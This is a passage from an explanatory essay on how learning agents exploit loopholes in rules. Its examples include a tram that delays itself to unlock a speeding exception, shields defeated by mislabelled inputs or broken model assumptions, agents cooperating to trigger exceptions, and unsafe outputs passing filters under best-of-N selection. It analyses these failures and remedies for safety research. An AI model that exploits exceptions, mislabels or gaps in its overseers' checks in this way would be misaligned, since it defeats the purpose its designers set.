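Q_D keeps only the lowest score along the route, instead of adding up the scores as ordinary Q-values do. In these examples, an exception continues to apply once it starts, so in a sum every further step would add another −1. An agent that took a longer route would then seem more responsible for an exception it did nothing to cause.

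### A tram that makes itself late

In one of Alcaraz's examples, a self-driving tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram starts at a stop, on time, but it can earn more by waiting for extra passengers until it is late and then speeding to make up the time.

The program calculates violations from two scores. C is −1 if the tram exceeds the limit at any point, whether or not it has an excuse, and D is −1 if it is late, which suspends the rule. The violation score is then

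V = min(0, C − D)

The thesis compares staying at the stop, leaving on time, and waiting and then speeding. The table below adds two more options, and its rewards are made up for illustration.

| Option | D | C | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave on time, keep to the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Leave on time, speed | 0 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Wait, keep to the limit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
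| Wait, speed | −1 | −1 | 0 | 12 |

If the tram speeds while on time, V is −1 − 0 = −1, which is a violation. If it makes itself late first, V is −1 − (−1) = 0, so the program records no violation. A tram that maximises reward will wait and then speed. So will a tram that prioritises avoiding violations over maximising reward, because waiting and then speeding has the highest reward of the four options with a violation score of 0.

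This meets all three conditions for a loophole. The tram complies with the rule as written. It also defeats the purpose of the exception, which was to help a delayed tram catch up, and it earns 12 instead of the 8 it would get by leaving on time.

The responsibility test closes the loophole. At the stop, Q_D is −1 for waiting and 0 for leaving, so a tram that waits is responsible for being late. The program then gives it a score of −1 for speeding, even though V is still 0. If the tram's priorities are, in order, to avoid violations, to avoid using exceptions it is responsible for, and to maximise reward, it leaves on time and earns 8.

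The exception still applies when the tram can't avoid the delay. If a broken signal holds the tram at the stop, Q_D is −1 for every action, so no other action scores higher. The tram therefore isn't responsible for the delay and may speed to catch up.

### Six test cases

Alcaraz tests this approach on six small problems, which differ in whether the exception comes from the agent or from outside, whether the agent can reach the main goal while fully complying with the rules, and whether there is a second goal that it can reach only by bringing about the exception. These three features give eight combinations, but Alcaraz discards two as impossible because an agent can't bring about an exception that already applies.

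Two cases concern a car whose road is completely blocked, which is the only situation in which it may drive on the pavement. In one case it has no other route, so it should use the pavement. In the other it has a longer route, which it should take.

In two cases, a household on a smart grid draws energy from a shared pool. It may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from the pool. In the first case, the household deliberately uses slightly too little so that it can buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. Alcaraz says it should use the optimal amount and not buy. In the second, the household uses less because it gives some energy to its neighbours, which is a goal in itself. Alcaraz thinks it may then buy.

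The remaining cases concern the tram. In the harder version, its stop is so busy that serving more passengers counts as a second goal. The tram should wait for them and then keep to the limit, because it can make up the time with a shorter wait at the next stop, which is quieter.

Alcaraz compares three methods, each of which ranks its objectives in strict order of priority. The basic method uses the order from the tram example:

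1. Avoid violations.
2. Avoid using exceptions that the agent is responsible for.
3. Maximise reward.

This method fails in the case where the road is blocked but a longer route is open. The car didn't cause the blockage, so it may use the exception, and driving on the pavement is quicker than taking the longer route.

The "compliant" method fixes this by adding two objectives that take priority over reward. The agent first tries to reach as many goals as possible, and then to do what the rule normally requires, even when an exception applies. Since both routes get the car to its destination, it takes the longer one, which keeps it off the pavement. Reaching goals comes first because otherwise a car with no other route would stop at the obstacle and never arrive.

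The "opportunist" method uses the same order but changes what counts as misuse of an exception. Using an exception isn't misuse if it came about on a route to a goal that involved no violation and no expected misuse of an exception the agent had caused. The household that shares energy with its neighbours can therefore buy more afterwards. The same allowance applies to the tram at the busy stop, but the tram still doesn't speed, because it can reach its goals within the limit and the method ranks compliance higher when no goals are lost by complying.

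| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Basic | Compliant | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no other route | use the pavement | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Blocked road, longer route | take the longer route | uses the pavement | uses the pavement | correct | correct |
| Smart grid | don't buy | breaks the rule | correct | correct | correct |
| Smart grid, sharing | share, then buy | breaks the rule | shares, doesn't buy | shares, doesn't buy | correct |
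| Tram | leave on time | waits, then speeds | correct | correct | correct |
| Tram, busy stop | wait, keep to the limit | breaks the rule | correct | correct | correct |
| **Total correct** | | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

The policy that only maximises reward is a weak point of comparison because it ignores the rule, and three of its five failures are plain violations. The other two, its use of the pavement and its behaviour in the simpler tram case, are norm avoidance.

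A fairer comparison would be with an agent that avoids violations first and then maximises reward. Judging by Alcaraz's descriptions of the rewards, that agent would probably get two cases right: the blocked road with no other route, and the household that shares. In the other four it would use an exception when it shouldn't. The basic method corrects three of those four, but it also stops the sharing household from buying.

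### Weaknesses of the repair

The six environments are tiny, with about nine states in the largest. Alcaraz built them by hand from the same features that the methods use to make decisions. A perfect score therefore shows that the opportunist method works as designed, but not that it would work on a problem someone else wrote.

The outcome of every action in these environments is also certain, which makes responsibility easy to determine. When outcomes depend on chance, the test makes no allowance for small differences in probability. Suppose a tram has a 3% chance of running late if it leaves promptly and a 5% chance if it waits for a passenger in a wheelchair to board. If it waits and then runs late, it counts as responsible and loses the right to catch up, although nobody would call helping the passenger a trick. Alcaraz acknowledges that the correct behaviour may differ when outcomes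 are uncertain, and suggests a tolerance margin. But an agent could use up that margin, just as the courier could use up any risk its designer had agreed to ignore.

The compliant and opportunist methods also require someone to label the goal states. Alcaraz hopes software could find these goals automatically. Under the opportunist method, though, the labels also determine which reasons for causing an exception are acceptable. If "share energy with neighbours" is a goal that the household either reaches or doesn't, giving away a tiny amount may be enough to reach it. The household could then use this new loophole to buy as much energy as it liked.

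The correct answer for the sharing household is also open to dispute. Alcaraz acknowledges this and recommends the compliant method to anyone who thinks the household shouldn't buy. On that view, the compliant method gets all six cases right and the opportunist gets five. The answer depends on the exception's purpose. If it exists to help households that run short, buying back the energy they gave away seems fine, but stockpiling it until prices rise does not. The test case doesn't separate these two uses, because the household can only buy or not buy.

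Several agents could also create exceptions for one another, a possibility Alcaraz leaves to future research. For example, two trams could take turns blocking each other's track for a minute. Each tram would be delayed by the other and could have done nothing to make its own delay less likely. Both could then speed without being responsible for the exception they used.

### Rewriting the rule or blocking the way

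A designer could instead try to fix the rule, so that the tram's exception applies only "when behind schedule because of traffic or a fault". This is simpler than learning several extra tables of Q-values, but it requires a label for the cause of the delay, and the designer has to think of the trick in advance. Alcaraz doubts that careful drafting is a realistic solution, because flaws have gone unnoticed many times in the history of computing.

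Another option is to prohibit the step that leads to the exception. Neufeld and colleagues tried something similar to keep Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Ghosts become edible when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so the researchers prohibited Pac-Man from entering the squares that held the pellets. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won only 13.9% of them, compared with 90.7% under the simple ban on eating ghosts. When the researchers prohibited whole areas around the pellets, Pac-Man won no games, because those areas also contained food it had to eat to win.

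The supervisor caused some of these losses. Pac-Man's policy didn't take the blocked squares into account, so Pac-Man sometimes stood still waiting to go through one. Training an agent with the rule in force can reduce this problem. In Neufeld's smaller maze, Pac-Man won 46.6% of games when a supervisor enforced the ban on an agent trained without it, and 86.3% when training had also penalised eating the ghost.

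A narrower prohibition can have very little effect on performance. In another test, Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, and kept it out of a few hazardous places when a ghost was nearby. It won about 90% of games and ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra restriction, so the test doesn't show that the restriction was necessary.

### Can an artificial agent have an ulterior motive?

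Alcaraz argues that norm avoidance is hard to prevent in people because they can lie about their intentions and have rights that limit what a law can demand. But artificial agents "cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions" and have no rights, so designers can hold them to a higher standard.

The part about sincerity is plausible for a table of Q-values, which contains no statement of the agent's reasons, but less plausible for language models, which can give false reasons for what they do.

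The part about instrumental intentions is hard to accept even for the tram. Waiting is worth 12 if the tram can speed afterwards and only 6 if it can't, while leaving on time is worth 8. The tram waits only because being late allows it to speed. It may have no intentions in the human sense, but lateness is a means to an end in its policy.

The opportunist method doesn't check why an agent pursued a goal, so it treats a household that shares energy only to be allowed to buy more the same as one that would share anyway. Retraining the agents without the reward for buying could reveal the difference.

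Other researchers do attribute intentions to artificial agents. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues define disobedience as an intentional violation of a norm and argue that an intelligent agent should be capable of it. Van der Torre co-wrote both that paper and the 2025 paper on norm avoidance.

### Is it a kind of reward hacking?

In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flawed reward, as the robot arm did when it flipped the Lego block. Alcaraz considers norm avoidance a separate problem, because the agent still accomplishes its task, but in a way the designer didn't expect. The distinction helps locate the fault. The tram's reward for carrying passengers is fine, and changing it would not fix the exception.

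But these methods also turn compliance into a number for the agent to optimise. In Neufeld's 2022 method, the agent receives a penalty when a theorem prover can show that its action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise. That score imperfectly measures whether the agent respects the rule's purpose. A tram that waits and then speeds defeats that purpose without penalty, so norm avoidance looks very much like reward hacking of the compliance score instead of the task reward.

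Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies achieve the best compliance score. A penalty ten times larger would therefore not stop the tram from making itself late, because the penalty never applies to a late tram.

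## When a rule's symbols misreport the world

Designers can block violations with a shield instead of penalising them. A shield comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for every agent, however well trained. But the guarantee is about labels, so it applies to the world only if the labels and the shield's model of the environment are right.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a program can build a shield for a learning agent from a rule and a rough model. One of their examples is the water tank mentioned earlier. It holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Whenever the controller opens or closes the valve, it must leave it that way for at least three seconds. The construction has four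 steps:

1. **The rule.** The designer writes a formula, and a program turns it into an automaton. The formula must be a safety rule, which means that every violation happens at some definite moment. "Never overflow" qualifies. "Eventually visit the mat" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't visited the mat yet still could.
2. **The model.** The designer describes which labels can follow which actions. This description, called an abstraction, needs no probabilities and can be very coarse, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
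3. **The game.** The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. The environment picks any label that the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The program finds every position from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule forever, whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 positions.
4. **The block.** During a run, the shield keeps track of the current position and allows an action only if it leads to another safe position. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace unsafe choices.

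The third step lets the shield act before trouble is visible. If the controller opens the valve, up to 6 litres can flow in before the controller is allowed to close it again, and possibly nothing will flow out. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank can lose 3 litres if the valve is closed, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

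Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then lead to a violation of the rule, whatever the agent did next.

### What the guarantee covers

If the agent can act only through the shield, the model allows everything the environment does, and the labels are right, then no policy can break the formula. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns or what it is rewarded for, so more training, a larger network or a bigger reward for breaking the rule makes no difference. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one action.

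Optimization can then exploit only what the formula leaves open and any errors in the model or the labels. Because of gaps in the formulas, a shield for the original mat rule would let the delivery robot wipe its clean wheels and then drive through the mud, and a shield for the tram's speed limit would let a late tram speed.

The experimental results were consistent with the guarantee. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and did not lower the agent's score. The program built each of the shields for the car, the water tank and two grid worlds in about two seconds or less.

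But these tests gave the shield ideal conditions. In Seaquest, the agent received only images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. In the grid worlds, the model of the environment was exact. The results show that shields work when their assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold elsewhere.

Designers also have to leave the shield on after training, because the trained policy may be dangerous without it. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent still collects the reward, the agent has no reason to stop choosing that action. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will replace the action every time.

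### A missing label

Suppose the delivery robot's designer writes "never enter mud" and builds a shield to enforce the rule. The shield blocks the straight route, so the robot takes the tiles and earns 7.29. Now suppose the labels come from a camera image taken on a dry day, when the mud was so pale that it was labeled as tile. The shield doesn't block the straight route, so the robot drives through the mud and earns 9, and the label "mud" doesn't appear in its trace.

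Whether this is a loophole depends on what counts as the rule. If the rule is the English sentence "never enter mud", the robot has broken it without anyone noticing. If the rule is the formula that the program checks, the robot has satisfied it, defeated its purpose, and earned more than it could by staying clean, so all three conditions hold. Either way, the wording is fine and the designer needs to fix the camera.

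Training makes such errors matter more than their number suggests, because an agent learns to follow high-reward routes, including those that cross hazards the labels miss. Suppose a camera labels a warehouse floor of 10,000 cells and mistakes one muddy cell for a clean one. The labels are 99.99% accurate, and a robot moving at random would rarely find the bad cell. But if the cell lies on the best route, a trained robot will cross it in every run. If the camera instead labels a clean cell as muddy, the robot only takes a detour.

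### When the model is wrong

Errors in the model have a similar effect. If the tank's valve wears out and lets in 3 litres per second, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres can add 9 litres in three seconds. The tank then overflows even though the shield approved the action.

In the original construction, the controller also wins the game automatically if the environment does something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting position a "paradise state". The automatic win makes sense when building the shield, because nobody can plan for an environment that might do anything. But every action counts as safe in a paradise state, so a shield built exactly this way would stop blocking actions after the first such event. An agent that could cause the event might gain from doing so, much as the robot in the maze escaped its duties by parking in the other robot's corner.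 Alshiekh and colleagues did not test this.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, try to repair the shield instead. They write each specification as a set of assumptions about the environment and a set of guarantees that the agent must meet if the assumptions hold. (GR(1) is the name of a class of such formulas for which programs can build controllers fairly quickly.)

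One example is a mine pump that must run after the water gets high but stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks one of the two guarantees, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

The repair happens while the system is running:

1. A monitor notices that the environment has broken an assumption and pauses the agent.
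2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. For the mine, it can drop the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A second program checks whether a controller could still meet every guarantee. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, it produces an example of how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses such examples to weaken the guarantees until a controller can meet them.

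In the mine, the first guarantee becomes "pump after high water, unless there is methane". Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification allows the event that broke the old one, that some controller can satisfy the new specification, and that the repair makes no assumption or guarantee stricter.

### What the repair achieved

The researchers trained neural-network agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. The reward is negative because it penalizes pumping, switching the pump and leaving the water high.

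| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller, no learning, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| CPO, trained under a violation budget | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained under a violation budget | 100% | 1% | −691 |

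The fixed shield let the agent take any action whenever the two guarantees conflicted, which cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. The agents trained under a violation budget did no better, because they had never encountered water and methane together during training. The repairing shield kept the agent compliant, with a score only 18 points lower than under the fixed shield. It also overrode the agent in 19% of steps, compared with 40% for the fixed shield.

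In the second test, which used Seaquest, the shield's model assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but the submarine actually used two per step once the supply fell to 48 out of 64. Agents with fixed shields ran out of oxygen in almost every game. Agents with the repairing shield never ran out, and scored 58.8 on average. A shield built in advance from the correct model scored 75.6. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also avoided running out, but scored only 20.0 and 22.5.

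These success rates are measured against the repaired rules, which require less than the original ones. In Seaquest, the submarine was also supposed to reach divers at various depths. A repair log published with the paper shows that the program deleted two of these rescue duties because the submarine was no longer guaranteed to fulfill them. Success in Seaquest depended only on oxygen, so the deletions could not lower the success rate. They were probably the right choice, since the submarine needs oxygen to rescue anyone, but "100% success" doesn't mean that the agent did everything the designer originally required.

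Logic doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken, either. Someone has to decide that by judging what the rules are for. In the mine, the program could have restored consistency by allowing the pump to run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the other guarantee instead, because they assume that running the pump in methane is the greater danger.

Some failures never reach the repair program because the monitor reads the same labels as the shield. If the methane sensor fails and reports clean air, high water and methane never appear together in the trace, so the monitor detects no broken assumption and the shield turns on the pump. Other assumptions can't be checked in finite time. For a version of the mine in which high water must always clear eventually, the researchers had to assume that methane always disappears for two steps in a row at some point. However long the methane has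 lasted, it could still disappear later, so the monitor can only issue a warning.

Repair could also give an agent a new way to bring about an exception, by breaking an assumption so that the program deletes an inconvenient duty. The agents in both experiments had some influence over whether the assumptions held. Pumping early can keep the water from getting high while there is methane, and the submarine's oxygen falls to 48 only if it stays underwater long enough. But the researchers had trained the agents where the assumptions always held, so the agents had no chance to learn to break them on purpose.

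### Shields that allow some risk

An ordinary shield treats anything that the model allows as a real threat. In an environment with unavoidable risk, it may find no safe position at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. For each action, their program computes the lowest achievable chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. The shield compares this with the safest action available and allows an action if

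δ × (its risk) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and δ is 0.5, the agent may take any action with a risk of up to 2%.

In Pac-Man, where a violation meant being caught by a ghost, the shield helped most in small mazes. During 300 training games in a maze with one ghost, Pac-Man won 84% with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts, the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three, 7% and 1%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, Pac-Man never won, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse, shielding eight crossings near the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

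This kind of shield needs a model of how likely each event is, whereas an ordinary shield needs only a model of what can happen. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes. Errors in such estimates accumulate, so the researchers looked only ten steps ahead, which was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

The shield also gives a weaker guarantee. Its risk calculation for each action assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but the agent may keep choosing risky actions. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They considered a stricter shield with a fixed limit on risk, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action.

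When one action is perfectly safe, the formula blocks every action that carries any risk, unless δ is 0. If the courier can stay at home with no risk or take the road with a one-in-a-thousand chance of skidding into the park, the shield blocks the road. The courier then stays at home, like the car in the garage. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ temporarily when an agent stops making progress, but here only a δ of 0 would help, and that would also allow the shortcut through the park. An agent might also learn to stall if the shield relaxes whenever progress stops, though they don't report seeing this.

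### How selection magnifies a checker's errors

Suppose a designer trains many delivery robots from different random starts, discards those that fail a safety check and deploys the one that earns the most. The check is good but imperfect. Each robot has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe and passing anyway. Among N robots, the chance that at least one such robot turns up is 1 − 0.99^N:

| Robots trained | Chance of at least one unsafe robot that passes |
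|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The designer deploys an unsafe robot only if it also earns more than every safe robot that passed. If earnings were unrelated to safety, the deployed robot would be unsafe about 1% of the time however many robots were trained, assuming the check passes nearly all robots. If unsafe robots always earned more than safe ones, training 100 robots would raise that chance to the full 63%. The second case is the more worrying one when a rule keeps an agent from a reward, because robots that ignore the rule can take the profitable shortcut.

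Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the same process in language models. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a safety filter rejects some of them, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They call it safety hacking when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe. Their filter is another neural network, not a formula, so its mistakes come from misclassifying answers. The mathematics applies to any checker that sometimes accepts unsafe candidates, including a correct formula applied to faulty labels.

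Their first theorem puts limits on how often this happens. Pick any score t. Let a be the chance that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same chance for an unsafe answer. The probability of safety hacking is then at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N

This is the probability that no safe answer beats t while at least one unsafe answer does. If u is 1% and safe answers never beat t, the probability is 63% for 100 answers, as with the robots. If safe answers beat t one time in a thousand, it is still 57%. A matching upper limit follows from the opposite event, in which some safe answer beats t and no unsafe one does.

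According to the second theorem, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows very large if, among the very highest scores, unsafe answers that pass the filter are sufficiently more common than safe ones. The filter's average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which only a fraction ε of answers are unsafe, yet about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) attempts give an unsafe result with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, a filter that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand would fail with 95% probability after about 3,000 attempts.

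In one simulation, 39% of all answers were safe and passed the filter, and 1% were unsafe and passed it. The safe answers were actually better, but the reward model's errors were five times larger on the unsafe ones, so some unsafe answers received extremely high scores. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one attempt to 99.96% with 8,192 attempts.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful prompts and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the rest. The share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% with one attempt to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork as the reward model and everything else unchanged, the share fell to 6.8%.

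That reversal shows that the ranking matters as much as the filter. With 256 attempts, only unsafe answers survived the filter in 1.6% of cases under either reward model. The difference came from the cases in which safe and unsafe answers competed. An unsafe answer won in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More selection can therefore make a system safer if the reward model tends to give its highest scores to safe answers. (The researchers had no perfect judge of safety either. They used a third model, so these figures measure how often two imperfect judges disagreed.)

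One remedy is for the program to choose at random among the accepted answers, favouring high scores only up to a limit, instead of always taking the top one. Wachi and colleagues prove that this keeps the unsafe share of its choices below a bound that doesn't grow with N. For example, suppose 1% of accepted answers are unsafe and the program's choices have a value of 2 on the paper's measure of concentration, where 1 means no preference among the answers. Then at most about 11% of its choices can be unsafe. The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through. With Skywork it did slightly worse than taking the top answer, at 8.7% against 6.8%.

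In reinforcement learning, each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. Wachi and colleagues think that this kind of search could magnify a filter's errors even more than independent attempts do, but their theorems cover only independent attempts.

### Proofs about what an AI system can do

A shield is a small example of a more ambitious idea called guaranteed safe AI. Its supporters want AI systems to come with proofs of safety. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that people can check. Like shields, the approach is attractive because a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that a capable agent would find and a tester would miss.

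The proof is only as reliable as the world model. A proof about the water tank would no longer have held for the real tank once the valve wore out. The problem is far worse for a system that talks to people or designs medicines, because nobody can write down every possible consequence of its actions.

One reply is to prove something narrower. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, leave the AI model and most of the world out of their proof. They verify the agent framework, which is the ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions such as deleting a file or sending data. In the proof, the language model is a procedure that may return any action whatsoever. A proof checker called Dafny then confirms two things:

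1. A simplified version of the framework obeys the safety policy whatever actions it receives.
2. Every step of the real framework matches a step of the simplified version in a way that preserves the policy.

Together these mean the framework never produces a forbidden effect, however clever or badly trained the model is. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a very small framework.

The guarantee has the same structure as a shield's, and similar gaps. It assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. The proof doesn't cover an agent that exploits a bug in the operating system, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage from such bugs but has no proof of its own. People still have to choose the right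 policy, and the proof can't cover properties such as honesty, which depend on what the model's words mean.

The labour of writing specifications and proofs has been another obstacle. Moon and Varshney credit Dalrymple and colleagues with identifying it in 2024 as a missing piece of guaranteed safe AI. For PocketFlow, language models wrote both, and separate checks rejected specifications that were vacuous or ruled nothing out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, expects AI coding agents to make proofs practical for much more software. It acknowledges that proofs can't remove every risk, but argues that securing even the parts people can define formally leaves an agent far fewer ways to exploit a system.

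That argument is sound but incomplete. Writing a proof also forces designers to state their assumptions, as when Georgescu and colleagues found that they had to assume the methane would clear. But having fewer weaknesses doesn't necessarily reduce risk proportionally, because an agent under strong optimization needs only one that it can use to increase its reward. It matters whether people can check the remaining assumptions.

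How much a proof can guarantee depends largely on where the rule's labels come from. The framework can tell without error whether the agent has asked to delete a file in a certain folder, because that is a fact about a command. Detecting mud in a cell requires a camera, and deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judgement. A proof can make the first kind of rule almost impossible to break from within the framework. For the other two, it shows only that the agent will follow the rule according to the labels it gets from the camera or the judge. The designer still has to find out how often those labels are wrong on the routes that earn the most reward.

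## Situations the rule-writer did not foresee

Correct labels help only with the things a rule mentions. Suppose the delivery robot's designer bans mud and the camera labels every muddy cell correctly, but a colleague leaves a laptop on the tiles. The robot drives over it, because no rule mentions laptops and driving on earns the reward. The designer can add a rule about laptops, but the next obstacle may be something else the rules don't mention, such as a coat or a cat.

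A common argument concludes that explicit rules must fail in open environments, where things can happen that nobody listed in advance. It has four premises:

1. **Finite rules.** A finite set of rules mentions only finitely many features of the world.
2. **Wider intent.** What the rule-writers want depends on other features too.
3. **Sacrifice.** An optimizer gives up unmentioned features whenever that increases its reward.
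4. **Strength.** A stronger optimizer finds more ways to do so.

If all four hold, better training makes the same rules work less well.

### Why rule-writers leave gaps

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of rules. He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in cases they never considered.

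Hart's second reason is a problem for the argument because if nobody had decided what they wanted in a new case, the agent has no intent to defeat. The case is then ambiguous, like the one about basic economy tickets. The laptop case is different because the designer, if asked, would have said at once that the robot shouldn't crush it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into the same obstacle when he tried to describe everyday actions in logic. A person can cross a river in a rowing boat, provided the boat doesn't leak, the oars aren't broken, the oars fit the boat, and so on, with no obvious end to the list of conditions. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

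Economists find similar gaps in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention exceptions, but the parties don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't imagine every case, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court couldn't verify some conditions. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallel reasons for flawed rewards in AI and conclude that these flaws are routine and largely unavoidable.

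### Nine hours in a library

In a small example, an agent divides nine hours of a librarian's time among issuing loans (A hours), shelving (B hours) and helping readers (C hours). The true value of a plan is √A + √B + √C, so the first hour on a job adds more value than the fifth. The best plan gives each job three hours and is worth 5.20. But the library's software counts only loans, so the agent's reward is A.

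| Rules | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| B at least 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.83 |
| B and C at least 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.65 |
| B and C at least 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |
| B and C at least 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| B and C at least 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |

The rules help, but the agent always stops exactly at the minimum, because every further hour of shelving or helping readers would take an hour from loans. Minimums of three hours produce the best plan, and minimums of four are too high, but a designer who could choose the right number would already know how to divide the time.

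Under the shelving rule alone, the agent leaves no time for readers. Whether this is a loophole depends on the rule's purpose. The rule has worked if the designer only wanted the returned books off the floor. But if the designer wanted to stop loans from crowding out the library's other work, the agent's plan follows the rule while defeating its purpose, and it earns more reward than any plan that leaves time for readers.

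### What happens to omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is general. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a person values, each with a lowest possible level. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

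Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest level. To prove this, suppose the final plan still gave readers half an hour. The agent could earn more reward by moving some of that time to loans, so the plan wasn't final.

The theorem also covers rules that set a minimum, because such a rule raises the lowest level an attribute can reach. Under the shelving rule, time spent shelving ends up at one hour and time spent helping readers ends up at zero.

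The proof assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for another. Without that assumption, an agent may have no reason to sacrifice an unmentioned feature. For example, the scheduling agent would not change the colour of the library's walls, because repainting them would not produce any loans.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that optimizing an incomplete reward in these cases eventually brings the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

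Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this last condition matters a great deal. The librarian can't spend fewer than zero hours with readers, so even the plan with no rules is worth 3.00. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes every measure of value with a worst possible level, even though optimizing an incomplete reward can do harm under those measures too.

Neth therefore proposes a different condition, which compares the result with the start. Optimization must end in a worse state than it began if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. The condition holds if the library starts with three hours for each job, because the best plan without any help for readers is worth only 4.24, compared with 5.20 for the starting plan.

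Now suppose the library starts with one hour for each job and six hours unassigned, for a true value of 3.00. Under the shelving rule, the agent can first give the six free hours to loans, which raises the true value to 4.65. Then it moves the readers' hour to loans as well, and the true value falls to 3.83. The agent's reward rises at both steps. The library still ends up better off than it started, so an incomplete set of rules doesn't always make optimization harmful overall.

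### Hackable rewards, and whether the result covers rules

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it is to avoid the problem with a simplified reward that never conflicts with what designers want. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, a cleaning plan never earns more reward than one the owner prefers.

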